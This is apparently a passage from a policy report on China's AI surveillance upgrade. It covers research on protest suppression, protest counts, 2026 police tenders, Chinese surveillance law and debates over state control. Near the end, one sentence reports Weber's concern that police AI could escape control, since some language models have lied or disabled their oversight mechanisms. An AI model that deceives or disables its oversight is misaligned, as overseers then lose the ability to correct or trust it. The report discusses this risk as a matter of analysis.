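Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations. AI bought by agencies other than the police had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect a modern or well-run local government. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion had the same effect as AI. They could not observe how the technology worked, but they suggest police may have identified new faces at protests, followed suspects or put people off taking part.

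The news data are a weaker point. By the study's averages, about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. If the authorities in places with more AI also kept more unrest out of the news, the AI would look more effective than it was. But Beraja and colleagues found similar results for all three kinds of event, and similar totals in reports by Radio Free Asia. They also cite research finding that censors at the time generally allowed news of local unrest.

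The age of the data is a bigger obstacle to applying the findings now. The contracts end in 2019, before text search, vision-language models and the ministry's 2024 order. Police were then buying tools that match faces, and nobody has run the same test on behaviour alerts. Later purchases may also achieve less, because a force that can already identify most people at a protest gains little from doing it slightly better. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

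### Protest in 2025 and 2026

People in China still protest often. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026), a count based on news, civil society groups and social media, recorded 5,343 acts of dissent in 2025. The table adds figures from its issue for July to September 2025, *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) and Newtalk's report on the latest issue.

| Period | Recorded events | Change on a year earlier |
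|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,704 | – |
| 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Freedom House believes that censorship explains much of the 2026 drop in its count of protests. On 12 February, the internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half between March and June. The drop in the count therefore can't simply be credited to the new cameras that towns were buying at the time.

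If censorship had hidden half of all protests from the count, the true figure for April to June would have been roughly 1,690, about 10 per cent more than the figure of about 1,540 a year earlier. That correction is probably too large, because Douyin is only one of several sources. Protest may have fallen, risen or stayed about the same.

Even the 2025 figures leave out many protests. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of that year, two-thirds had disappeared. Censors most often removed posts about petitioners, about protests in Beijing or Xinjiang, and about police detaining or hitting people. The count is therefore probably least complete for the protests officials consider most sensitive.

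Most recorded protests are about money or property. Workers led 44 per cent of those between July and September 2026, and homeowners led 27 per cent. More than half of the workers' protests were at construction sites. Newtalk also reports that protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, and links them to local governments' dependence on land sales. A town's shortage of money can delay its camera purchases and also give its residents a reason to protest.

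### What continued protest shows

The rise in protests in 2025 suggests that people can still protest in public despite surveillance. The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping's China* (2022) made the same point before the current upgrade began, when the authorities were already using cameras, grid policing and lists of a "targeted population". Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* goes further and treats continued protest as evidence that the Party is failing.

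That conclusion is too strong, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without surveillance, and people had more economic reasons to complain. In the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, protests over unpaid wages rose by 60 per cent from a year earlier. The total number of protests rose, but it could have risen further without AI. The weather study is consistent with this, because it found only a partial effect on surges.

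Surveillance may also work better against some protesters than others. Construction workers demanding unpaid wages usually want officials to know who is owed money, so being identified on camera is not much of a threat to them. They also don't need to organise in secret, because they already share a site and an employer. Someone planning a protest against the Party has much more to lose from being identified and may have to contact strangers to find support. If surveillance mainly stops protests against the Party, the total number of protests could stay high while political ones became rarer. The protest counts are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because censorship also hides political protests.

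Some protests start too suddenly for a watch list to help police. Freedom House has found at least 28 cases since 2024 in which a death, injury or other personal tragedy brought hundreds of people onto the streets, usually because they thought officials had handled it badly. A large protest in Chongqing in June 2026 began with a case of animal abuse. Police could hardly have known in advance who would come. They might have learned from a crowd alert that people were gathering, but by then bystanders could also have reported it.

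Officials may be satisfied if protests stay small and end quickly. *China*, an October 2026 update by the civil liberties group Civicus Monitor, reports that protests take place but the authorities soon suppress them. Freedom House also reports that the authorities have repressed protests by small businesses more often since the start of 2025. Neither group measured whether cameras helped police arrive sooner. To find out, researchers would need to know when each protest began and when police arrived, in places with and without the new software.

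Researchers could also repeat the weather test with contracts from 2024 onwards and Freedom House's protest counts. But the results would be hard to trust unless the censorship campaign hid the same share of protests everywhere.

### What the 2026 tenders document

Olcott reports that the upgrade gives the state more power to "predict potential unrest in real time". The tenders that outsiders can examine are much less explicit about politics. The table separates the contents of the 2026 documents from the evidence of political use, which is mostly older.

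| Political use | In the 2026 tenders | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following listed petitioners or activists | Anting wants room for at least 10,000 blacklists but does not say who will be on them | Police lists of key persons include petitioners; an undated Shanghai equipment list refers to key persons and stability maintenance |
| Detecting a gathering | Yaodu wants alerts for abnormal behaviour; Anting's specifications include no crowd alarm | Companies sell crowd alerts, and Zhangjiang ordered one in 2023 |
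| Identifying people after a protest | Beihai wants to extend software that reconstructs people's movements | Authorities visited participants at home after the 2022 lockdown protests |
| Predicting who will protest | No such requirement in the specifications described above | The Xinjiang platform and patents for protest warnings |

The first three uses are reasonable inferences. Police already keep political lists, and a system that can track fugitives by their faces can also track petitioners. Anting's officials would only need to add a name, without buying anything else, and a tender would not record that decision. Predicting who will protest is a bigger step because it requires more than cameras.

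Insiders described early installations around government buildings. Petitioners often gather there, which suggests the systems may be used against protest, but any government would also guard such buildings against bombs and break-ins. Better evidence would be a tender requiring alerts when people unfold banners, or a log showing which alerts police acted on.

Police can also find dissidents without cameras. HRIC describes a UN report on digital tracking and freedom of assembly, which finds that the phone platforms WeChat and Alipay create detailed records of people's lives and that everyday tasks expose protesters in Hong Kong to police tracking. If police arrest an organiser who paid for banners by phone, they may have identified that person from the payment record rather than from the new cameras.

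### Hikvision's reply

Hikvision told Olcott that its products "are designed to record the objective, real world". It said AI makes work more efficient by automating routine tasks that used to depend on people reviewing footage.

Text search saves time, and Beraja and colleagues' finding that police forces hired fewer people after buying AI also suggests that the technology replaces some labour. This can widen political surveillance, which is limited partly by a shortage of labour. An officer who needs a whole day to trace one protester through recorded video will probably trace only the most important protesters, but could trace dozens if each search took ten minutes.

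The claim about recording an objective world fits a plain camera better than the products Hikvision now sells. A recording may show 40 people standing outside a government office. A behaviour alert also classes the scene as abnormal, using a rule that someone chose, and a blacklist alarm depends on whose faces the police have added. The customer can set the rule and keep the list, so Hikvision doesn't necessarily make either choice. But it does decide which functions to offer, and it could refuse to sell an alarm that singles out people by ethnicity and still offer faster searches for missing children.

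## What Chinese law permits

Chinese law mostly lets police decide whose faces go on a blacklist and what an officer does after an alert. It has stricter rules about where cameras may be installed and who may view the footage.

Three texts contain most of these rules. The NPC Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) ranks highest. The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025) rank second and took effect on 1 April 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) with the Ministry of Public Security. The measures rank lowest and took effect on 1 June 2025.

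| Text | Main requirements | Whom it binds | Room for the police | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | A legal basis, a clear purpose and notice to the person | Companies and state bodies | No consent needed for legal duties; no notice if it would hinder them | The internet regulator and other departments; for state bodies, also their superiors |
| Camera regulation | Cameras must be necessary for public security, signposted and registered | Whoever installs or runs cameras in public places | May consult footage for their legal duties | The police |
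| Facial recognition measures | Necessity, notice, an impact assessment, and a filing once 100,000 people's faces are stored | Any organisation that decides how to process faces | Notice and storage rules give way to other laws and State Council regulations | The internet regulator, the police and other departments |

### Cameras and footage

China built most of its camera network before a national regulation covered it. The government published a first draft in November 2016, but Sixth Tone reports that progress then stalled for years. The final text took effect long after the 2020 deadline for Sharp Eyes.

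The regulation makes local governments responsible for cameras on main roads, squares and bridges and around important guarded sites, and they must pay for them from their own budgets. Whoever runs a station, school, hospital or shopping centre installs the cameras there. All of these cameras must be necessary for public security, but the regulation contains no test of necessity, and no independent body has to approve a new camera. The regulation bans cameras altogether in private spaces such as hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms.

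Local governments must also make full use of what they already have and avoid building the same thing twice. A town that connects an AI PC to its old cameras follows this instruction closely.

Operators must put up clear signs, and must register with the county police within 30 days of switching a system on. County police also handle the registration of any cameras they run themselves. According to a Beijing police notice, operators of older systems had until 1 July 2025 to register on a ministry website, or offline if the organisation was sensitive. Operators must give details including the number, type and location of their cameras and how long they store footage. The required details do not include software, so a town could probably add behaviour alerts to its existing cameras without updating its registration.

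Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, after which they must delete any that has served its purpose. The regulation sets no maximum retention period, so police who intend to keep following a petitioner can argue that they still need footage of that person.

Police may consult footage for investigations, emergencies and other legal duties, but only as far as the duty requires. Operators must log each time someone looks up footage, with that person's name, unit and reason. An investigator could use the log to find out whether an officer had used footage to track a former partner.

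These rules cover collecting, sending, showing and storing video, the functions that define a video system under the regulation. The regulation sets no accuracy standard for behaviour alerts and no rules on what officers may do when they get one.

### Identifying a face

The Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data and a person's whereabouts as sensitive, so a company usually needs separate consent to use them. Police need no consent if the use is necessary for their legal duties, but they must stay within the powers and procedures set by other laws.

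Chinese law allows images from public cameras to be used only for public security, unless the person shown agrees to another use. This bars police from selling the images to a shop, but probably not from moving a person's image from a list of fugitives to a list of petitioners, because officials treat both crime and protest as public security matters.

Under the facial recognition measures, an organisation must tell people who is collecting their facial data, why, and for how long. It must assess the effect on their rights beforehand and keep the assessment for at least three years. It must also store the data on the facial recognition device and not send it over the internet.

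The measures do not explicitly exempt the police. But the rules on notice and storage do not apply where a law or State Council regulation provides otherwise, and the police could argue that the camera regulation does, since it covers systems that transmit images. Police video is also often sent over a dedicated network, which may not count as the internet.

The filing rule has no such exception. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people has 30 working days to file its purposes, security measures and impact assessment with the internet regulator at provincial level or above. With millions of biometric images a day, Beihai's police would almost certainly have to file if officials apply the rule as written. Filing would at least give a body outside the police a description of the system, though the measures do not require the regulator's approval.

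### The police laws

The revised Public Security Administration Punishments Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers offences too minor to count as crimes. Police can use it to warn, fine or detain people without any judicial process, according to USALI's *This Week in Asian Law*. With a department head's approval, they can also take a suspect's photograph, fingerprints, blood or urine to establish facts in a case.

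The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers* describes opposition to the drafts of this law. The final law kept the second draft's requirement that police get a victim's consent before taking samples, but it does not require a suspect's consent.

The law also seals the records of these minor offences. Officials explained that sealing restricts access to the records but does not erase them, and that state agencies handling a case can still view them, according to City News Service's *China clarifies sealing of minor offense records under revised law*. Caixin Global's *China's Top Legislature Proposes Sealing All Records of Minor Offenses* (2025) reported experts' concerns that the exceptions were too broad and that nobody would ever have to delete the records. The public row was about drug offences. NPC Observer (2025) describes an "online firestorm"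 that broke out that November after official accounts pointed out that sealing would cover them.

The main statute on police powers, the People's Police Law, dates from 1995, and the legislature last amended it in 2012, according to NPC Observer's *People's Police Law of the People's Republic of China*. The ministry released a draft revision for public comment in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft revision to police law* (2026). But in April the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 listed the revision only as a preparatory project, along with the State Compensation Law, which governs payments to people whom officials have wronged. A revision of the Criminal Procedure Law was further along, with a first reading planned for the year.

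### Limits on companies and on the state

Companies face much heavier penalties than the police do. For a serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover, and can suspend its business. If a state body breaks the law, its superiors or a regulator order it to correct the problem and discipline the people responsible.

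The camera regulation also treats police differently from other organisations. An organisation that puts a camera in a changing room loses the equipment and is fined 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. Police who abuse a system answer to higher police or another "relevant" authority, and can be prosecuted if the abuse is a crime. This may be a weak check, because local police answer mainly to local leaders, who may have wanted the surveillance.

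Suppliers and contractors may not plant malicious programs or keep footage for themselves, and a supplier that finds a security flaw must report it. A business can't make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work. None of these rules prevents Hikvision from selling a blacklist alarm to the police. The facial recognition measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms, which CSET calls a loophole in its note on the translation. The Personal Information Protection Law has no matching exemption, so it still limits which faces companies can use for training.

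### A person lingering outside a government building

Suppose a woman stands opposite a county government building for twelve minutes. A camera flags her for lingering, and an operator runs her face through the police database and finds that police fined her two years ago during a petition.

The camera is probably lawful. If the building houses secret work, the regulation requires its occupants to agree to a camera nearby, but it doesn't require anyone to ask the woman.

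She would see a sign about the camera, but police would probably not tell her about the flag. State bodies don't have to notify people if doing so would hinder their duties, and police can easily argue that a warning would defeat the purpose of an alert. She might find out only when an officer walked up to her. The Police Law lets officers who show identification question and search people they suspect of an offence. The officer would decide whether lingering was suspicious enough to justify this.

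The rule on sealed records would probably not stop an officer from opening the record of the old fine. Police may disclose a sealed record only to state agencies that need it for a case and to bodies with a right to check it under state rules. An alert isn't yet a case, so a strict lawyer might object to the search. But the rule covers giving records to others, and the police already hold this one.

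If she asked for her data, the police could refuse on the same ground that allowed them not to tell her about the flag. The camera regulation lets people view footage to protect life, health or property if the operator agrees, so someone who had lost a handbag on that street would have a better claim to view the video used against her than she would.

Her chance of contesting the flag would depend on what was wrong with it. If the software had confused her with somebody else, she could demand a correction. If it had identified her correctly, the record that she stood there for twelve minutes would be accurate, and her complaint would be about how the police interpreted it.

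When an automated decision may significantly affect someone, the Personal Information Protection Law lets that person ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. The law's section on state bodies does not remove this right. But the police could reply that an officer made the decision after seeing the software's alert, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on the image.

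She would have more legal protection if the police punished her. Before doing so, they would have to tell her the facts and reasons and listen to her defence. Afterwards, she could ask for an official review or sue. If they only questioned her and added a note to her file, she would have no punishment to appeal against, but she could still request the data and sue if they refused.

She could also claim damages for misuse of her data. The organisation that used it would then have to prove that it was not at fault, which would help her against a shop or hotel. But to claim against the police, she would first have to show that there had been an alert.

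### The debate among Chinese jurists

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would cover more of this case. The most prominent proposal is by Chen Yongsheng of Peking University's law school, in *大数据预测警务的运作机理、风险与法律规制* (2024), an article in China Legal Science on the workings, risks and regulation of predictive policing. Chen accepts that big data has greatly improved the ability of police to solve and prevent crime, but warns that the data may be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and that errors and discrimination in the algorithms are hard to avoid or correct.

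Chen asks for standard procedures for collecting and processing data, a system for reviewing algorithms, and strict control over how police set up and use predictive systems. Current law partly meets the first request, because the Personal Information Protection Law requires organisations to keep data accurate enough to avoid harming people. It does much less to ensure that algorithms are reviewed, because organisations write their own impact assessments. These must cover legality, risks and effects on rights but need not state an error rate, so a camera system could pass even if nearly all its alerts were false.

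Liu (2025), a doctoral student at the same law school, is more concerned with power than accuracy in *The Power Logic of Artificial Intelligence Crime Prediction*. Liu argues that prediction began as an aid to police but now influences whom they pursue and the later stages of a case. The accused finds it harder to take part, and it becomes hard to assign responsibility for mistakes. A more accurate model would not solve these problems, and might make them worse if officials trusted it more.

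Liu therefore wants to separate predictions from prosecution, with different thresholds of proof and a presumption that the person is harmless. Under Liu's proposal, people would also get notice of a prediction and an explanation they can understand, and someone would review both the system and its individual results. Notice would probably matter most for the woman outside the government building, since she can hardly use her other rights without it.

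Both scholars had funding from Ministry of Justice research programmes, so the government is paying for some of the criticism. The legislature's 2026 plan includes preparatory work on AI legislation but gives no details.

Chen's proposal would probably affect more police work than Liu's rules on prosecution. Much preventive policing ends with a visit or a warning without reaching a prosecutor, so a higher threshold for prosecution would not affect it. Reviewing the algorithm before police use it could prevent some of those visits.

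## How far the upgrade strengthens state control

The law leaves police fairly free to use the new systems, so most of the limits on what the state gains from them are practical. Researchers disagree about how much those limits matter. They also tend to treat "the state" as one body, although the Party leadership in Beijing and the police in a county town often want different things.

### The labour of watching

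The simplest argument that the upgrade strengthens state control is that software can now watch the footage police lacked the staff to watch, which was most of what their cameras recorded. Yaodu's 175 cameras would record 4,200 hours of video a day, and watching it all at normal speed would take 525 people working eight-hour shifts. Police can use the time this software saves to watch more people.

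Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Olcott that the philosophy behind China's surveillance system "is becoming more comprehensive". Benson and Goldstein make a similar argument about phone and internet records, which used to require "armies of human analysts" to analyze. They think automation also lets police act on what they expect someone to do, whereas older methods mostly punished people for something they had said or done.

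The upgrade helps police find or flag people who are not on a watchlist, but only to a limited extent. An officer who has some reason to look for a stranger can find them in old footage within seconds. Behaviour alerts need no such reason, but most alerts about rare events are false.

Faster searches also add less to police capacity than their speed suggests, because officers still have to act on the results. Suppose an officer needs eight hours to trace a protester through recorded video and four more to visit and warn them. If software cuts the tracing to ten minutes, the search is 48 times as fast, but the officer can deal with only about three times as many people. That would still be a large increase in political policing.

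In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) agrees with Minxin Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, but expects machines to do more of this work. Police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025. At the Beijing conference that Wang attended, a ministry researcher said robots could reduce the need for street patrols if developers trained them to look for things like protest banners. Chinese police describe robots as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and according to Weber, robots may for now identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone.

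Some kinds of enforcement don't need a robot, because a computer can do things like refuse to sell someone a train ticket. Weber describes a city management system from the technology company Lenovo whose AI agents carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the system's first two cities. Weber imagines such agents keeping protesters off public transport for two days, though neither city is known to have done this.

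Local officials appear to have already used a cruder form of digital control. During the pandemic, a coloured health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel. In 2022, when people in Henan wanted to protest because rural banks had frozen their accounts, officials there reportedly turned their codes red to stop them (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). This took a list of names and access to the database, but no prediction and hardly any police.

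### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, applies the labour argument to authoritarian rule in general. Its premise is that such governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this need. That would matter because human enforcers get tired, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders.

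The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind because they have smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In this second scenario, Anthropic warns, "the best models enable automated repression at scale".

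Anthropic wants tighter export controls, action against the copying of American models, and government support for American AI exports. All three would help the company against its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

The link between advanced chips and street surveillance is fairly weak, since the new cameras need only small chips. The campaign in Xinjiang, Anthropic's main example of AI repression, depended far more on officials' willingness to detain people than on computing power.

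A system that read everyone's records would need much more computing power. Each token takes a model with 30 billion parameters about 60 billion operations. If the model read 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 English words) about each resident every day, a city of a million people would need about 17 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. The whole country would need about 24,000.

Export controls could delay such a project or make it more expensive, but they probably couldn't prevent it. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, those servers would contain 50,000 chips, about twice the calculated requirement. Truthful records for the model to read may be harder to get than the chips.

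In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the forecast. He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread through economies and armies, and that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also objects that more than two futures are possible. He likens the assumption that strong Chinese AI will entrench repression around the world to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy.

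Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. But counties would still need the money to buy better models, and even Anting did not order the most advanced software on sale. Slow diffusion on average, however, would do little to protect people in Beijing or Xinjiang, where the authorities have the most reason to buy early.

### Whether people restrain themselves

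Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance "doesn't need to achieve a very high accuracy or effectiveness" to work. People who believe someone is watching will think twice before doing anything the government might dislike. If this is right, a system that raises many false alarms could still strengthen state control.

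*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) provides some experimental support. (This is not the Xu who studied Guangzhou's crime figures.) In March 2019, Xu surveyed 539 students at two Chinese universities, on paper and in person. The students read about a university that had moved residents from a new dormitory to a worse one without a refund, and about a plan to complain to the Ministry of Education. Some then read that the university used student informers, some that it monitored students digitally, and the rest that the university did not know who was taking part.

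The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about the surveillance. The effects below are relative to the students who read that there was no surveillance.

| Outcome | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other residents expected to take part | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
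| Own willingness to take part (1–4) | 2.3 | No clear effect | −0.28 |
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear effect |

Digital surveillance made students expect a much smaller protest, and Xu's analysis suggests that this expectation was the main reason they became less willing to join. Digital surveillance damaged both trust and approval of the authorities less than informers did. Xu concludes that it can expand quickly without much public resistance.

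The dispute was hypothetical, though, and the protest was an online complaint. Xu also reminded the students that they could be punished. A student who has just read about monitoring and punishment may be more cautious than someone who walks past the same camera every day.

A milder reminder had a smaller effect in Kazakhstan, where Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, ran an online experiment with 5,025 people in November 2023. Telling people that the government might access information about their online activity reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who used foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. Assuring people of their privacy made no detectable difference, which suggests that fear of surveillance is easier to create than to remove.

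Neither experiment followed people for long. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) draws on fieldwork and two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of breaking rules. Adding more surveillance did not sustain the effect.

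If people judge the risk partly by what happens to their neighbours, a system that seldom catches anyone will gradually stop frightening them. This is a serious problem for the claim that accuracy hardly matters. An inaccurate system could still frighten people if police punished enough of those it flagged, but then fear would depend on the police again.

Visible cameras also seem to deter protest only nearby. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a block or two away. Camera density had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests.

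Cities where the authorities had bought facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Those cities may have differed in other ways, but the pattern agrees with the earlier study that used weather data. Police seem to gain more from identifying organisers than from deterring people with visible cameras.

Much of the upgrade is invisible to the public, so police would have to publicise it to deter anyone, and doing so could lose them some goodwill. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which draws on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control slightly increased people's negative emotions and greatly reduced their positive ones. Xu found no clear loss of approval, but the students in that study were judging a university over a housing dispute.

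### Poor information and the alarm threshold

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can give an autocrat reliable knowledge of the population. People who fear the police use coded language, leave their phones at home and pretend to be loyal. Local officials hide trouble when their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. A model trained on the resulting misleading records may still produce precise scores. Companies also overstate what their products can do.

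The state must also decide how suspicious a person has to look before police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also flags more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that a person is a real threat, M the cost to an official of missing a threat, and W the cost of wrongly treating a harmless person as one. An official who wants to keep expected costs down will act when:

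pM > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + M)

If a missed protest would harm a county leader 1,000 times as much as a wrongful visit, the leader will want police to visit anyone with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one. Beijing may worry more about public anger at wrongful visits. If it considers a missed protest only 100 times as harmful as a wrongful visit, it will want police to visit only people whose chance is above about 1 per cent. The two levels of government could then disagree about everyone between 0.1 and 1 per cent, even if they used the same software and trusted its scores.

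Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such conflicts to produce "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until people react and Beijing suddenly loosens it. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy in December 2022, after protests in several cities. This is weak evidence about predictive policing because health codes were meant to control infection and were only one part of a policy that was also straining the economy.

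The dilemma also holds only if treating innocent people as threats hurts the state. In Xinjiang it apparently hurt the authorities very little, and they were prepared to harm innocent people on a huge scale to avoid missing threats. The trade-off probably restrains them more in Shanghai, where the people wrongly targeted would include many whose support the Party wants.

Better models would produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, even if officials still had to choose a threshold. The state can gain a lot without perfect prediction, which Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly say is out of reach. They accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect. They also urge democracy activists to publicise these systems' failures so that people fear the systems less. This gives Anastasopoulos and Lian a reason to emphasise the failures themselves.

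Weber offers the best reply on information, which is that a live camera feed can show leaders a riot that a local official seeking promotion would have left out of a report. Authorities have begun sharing data across Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, and across Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Together these two regions contain about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population.

But video shows what people do in public, and an official still has to interpret it. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, often to eat breakfast there. Weber reports that the authorities had weeks to watch the rides with cameras and drones and still did not foresee how popular they would become. The authorities abruptly stopped the rides in November, when bicycles were clogging the highway. The cyclists were not hiding anything, so more honest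 data would hardly have helped.

### A way around a divided bureaucracy

In their November 2026 RAND report, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. They describe the adoption of AI as "a workaround, not a restructuring". The new platforms can give Beijing a better view of what is happening, but the same separate bodies still have to act on it.

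The history of Chinese policing supports this. According to Schwarck, the central government was already trying to link police records through the Golden Shield project in 2017, when Meng Jianzhu, then China's security chief, briefed the top leadership on using AI to predict threats to social order. Nine years later, the police in Changning were still buying equipment to connect to other cameras in their own district.

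A workaround may be enough for some purposes. To check whether a crowd has gathered, the central government needs only a connection to the camera, without a new chain of command. Divisions between authorities matter more when several of them have to respond. If a petitioner leaves Gansu for Beijing, police in both places may see the same alert, but each force may expect the other to return the petitioner, pay for the trip and take the blame.

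The divisions are also partly deliberate. Weber cites Pei's argument that the Party keeps several security agencies to avoid relying on any one of them. Their rivalry gives leaders different sources of information and keeps the agencies in check. A single national platform would weaken this protection, because whoever ran it could decide what everyone else saw.

That may be one of the new vulnerabilities that Mei and Rinaldi warn about. Weber suggests others, such as officers who trust the software too much and systems too complex for their commanders to understand. Weber also fears that police AI could escape control, because some language models have already lied or disabled their oversight mechanisms. There is no evidence that a Chinese police system has done this, but the risk would grow if AI agents began to carry out decisions without an officer's approval.

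### What Beijing gains over local police

Greater control over citizens doesn't automatically give Beijing greater control over the police. The four arguments have different implications for that relationship.

| Argument | What it implies for Beijing's control over local police | What researchers could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Automation saves labour | More control only if Beijing decides how police use the time saved | Which tasks officers take on after an upgrade |
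| Belief in surveillance changes behaviour | Officers follow rules more closely if they think Beijing is checking | Fewer improper searches after officers learn of an audit |
| Poor data misleads rulers | Less control, because misleading figures look objective | Incidents that witnesses report but police databases omit |
| AI is a workaround | A better view of local police, but little more power to direct them | Whether local forces act on central alerts that their own leaders dislike |

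Saving police time probably benefits local leaders at first. They pay for much of the equipment and choose the senior officers, so they can have officers spend the saved time policing protests that might damage the leaders' own careers. Replacing officers altogether with machines would make Beijing less dependent on local police, but only if Beijing controlled the machines.

The same software can also monitor the police. Fang Ce, who runs the police business at the speech recognition company iFlytek, suggested at the conference Wang attended that the company's software could look for misconduct by officers. But officers would probably learn faster than the public which checks were real. Chen and Zhan studied citizens, but if officers respond the same way, monitoring that never led to discipline would soon lose its effect on them.

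The ministry's checks on camera data already give Beijing some influence, but they don't show whether a bureau has blacklisted the right people. In the Henan case, the health codes could have worked as designed while local officials used them to protect themselves from a banking scandal.

Live video makes some local cover-ups harder, as Weber argues, but officials in Beijing can't watch every county. They need software to select which scenes to review, and local police can influence that selection by deciding where to put cameras and how to classify incidents. For example, police might record a protest over unpaid wages as a traffic obstruction.

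Seeing more of what local officials do could also create a political problem for Beijing. According to Weber, the security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints direct anger away from the central leadership. If Beijing can watch a county office turn petitioners away, the petitioners may reasonably ask why the central government did nothing.
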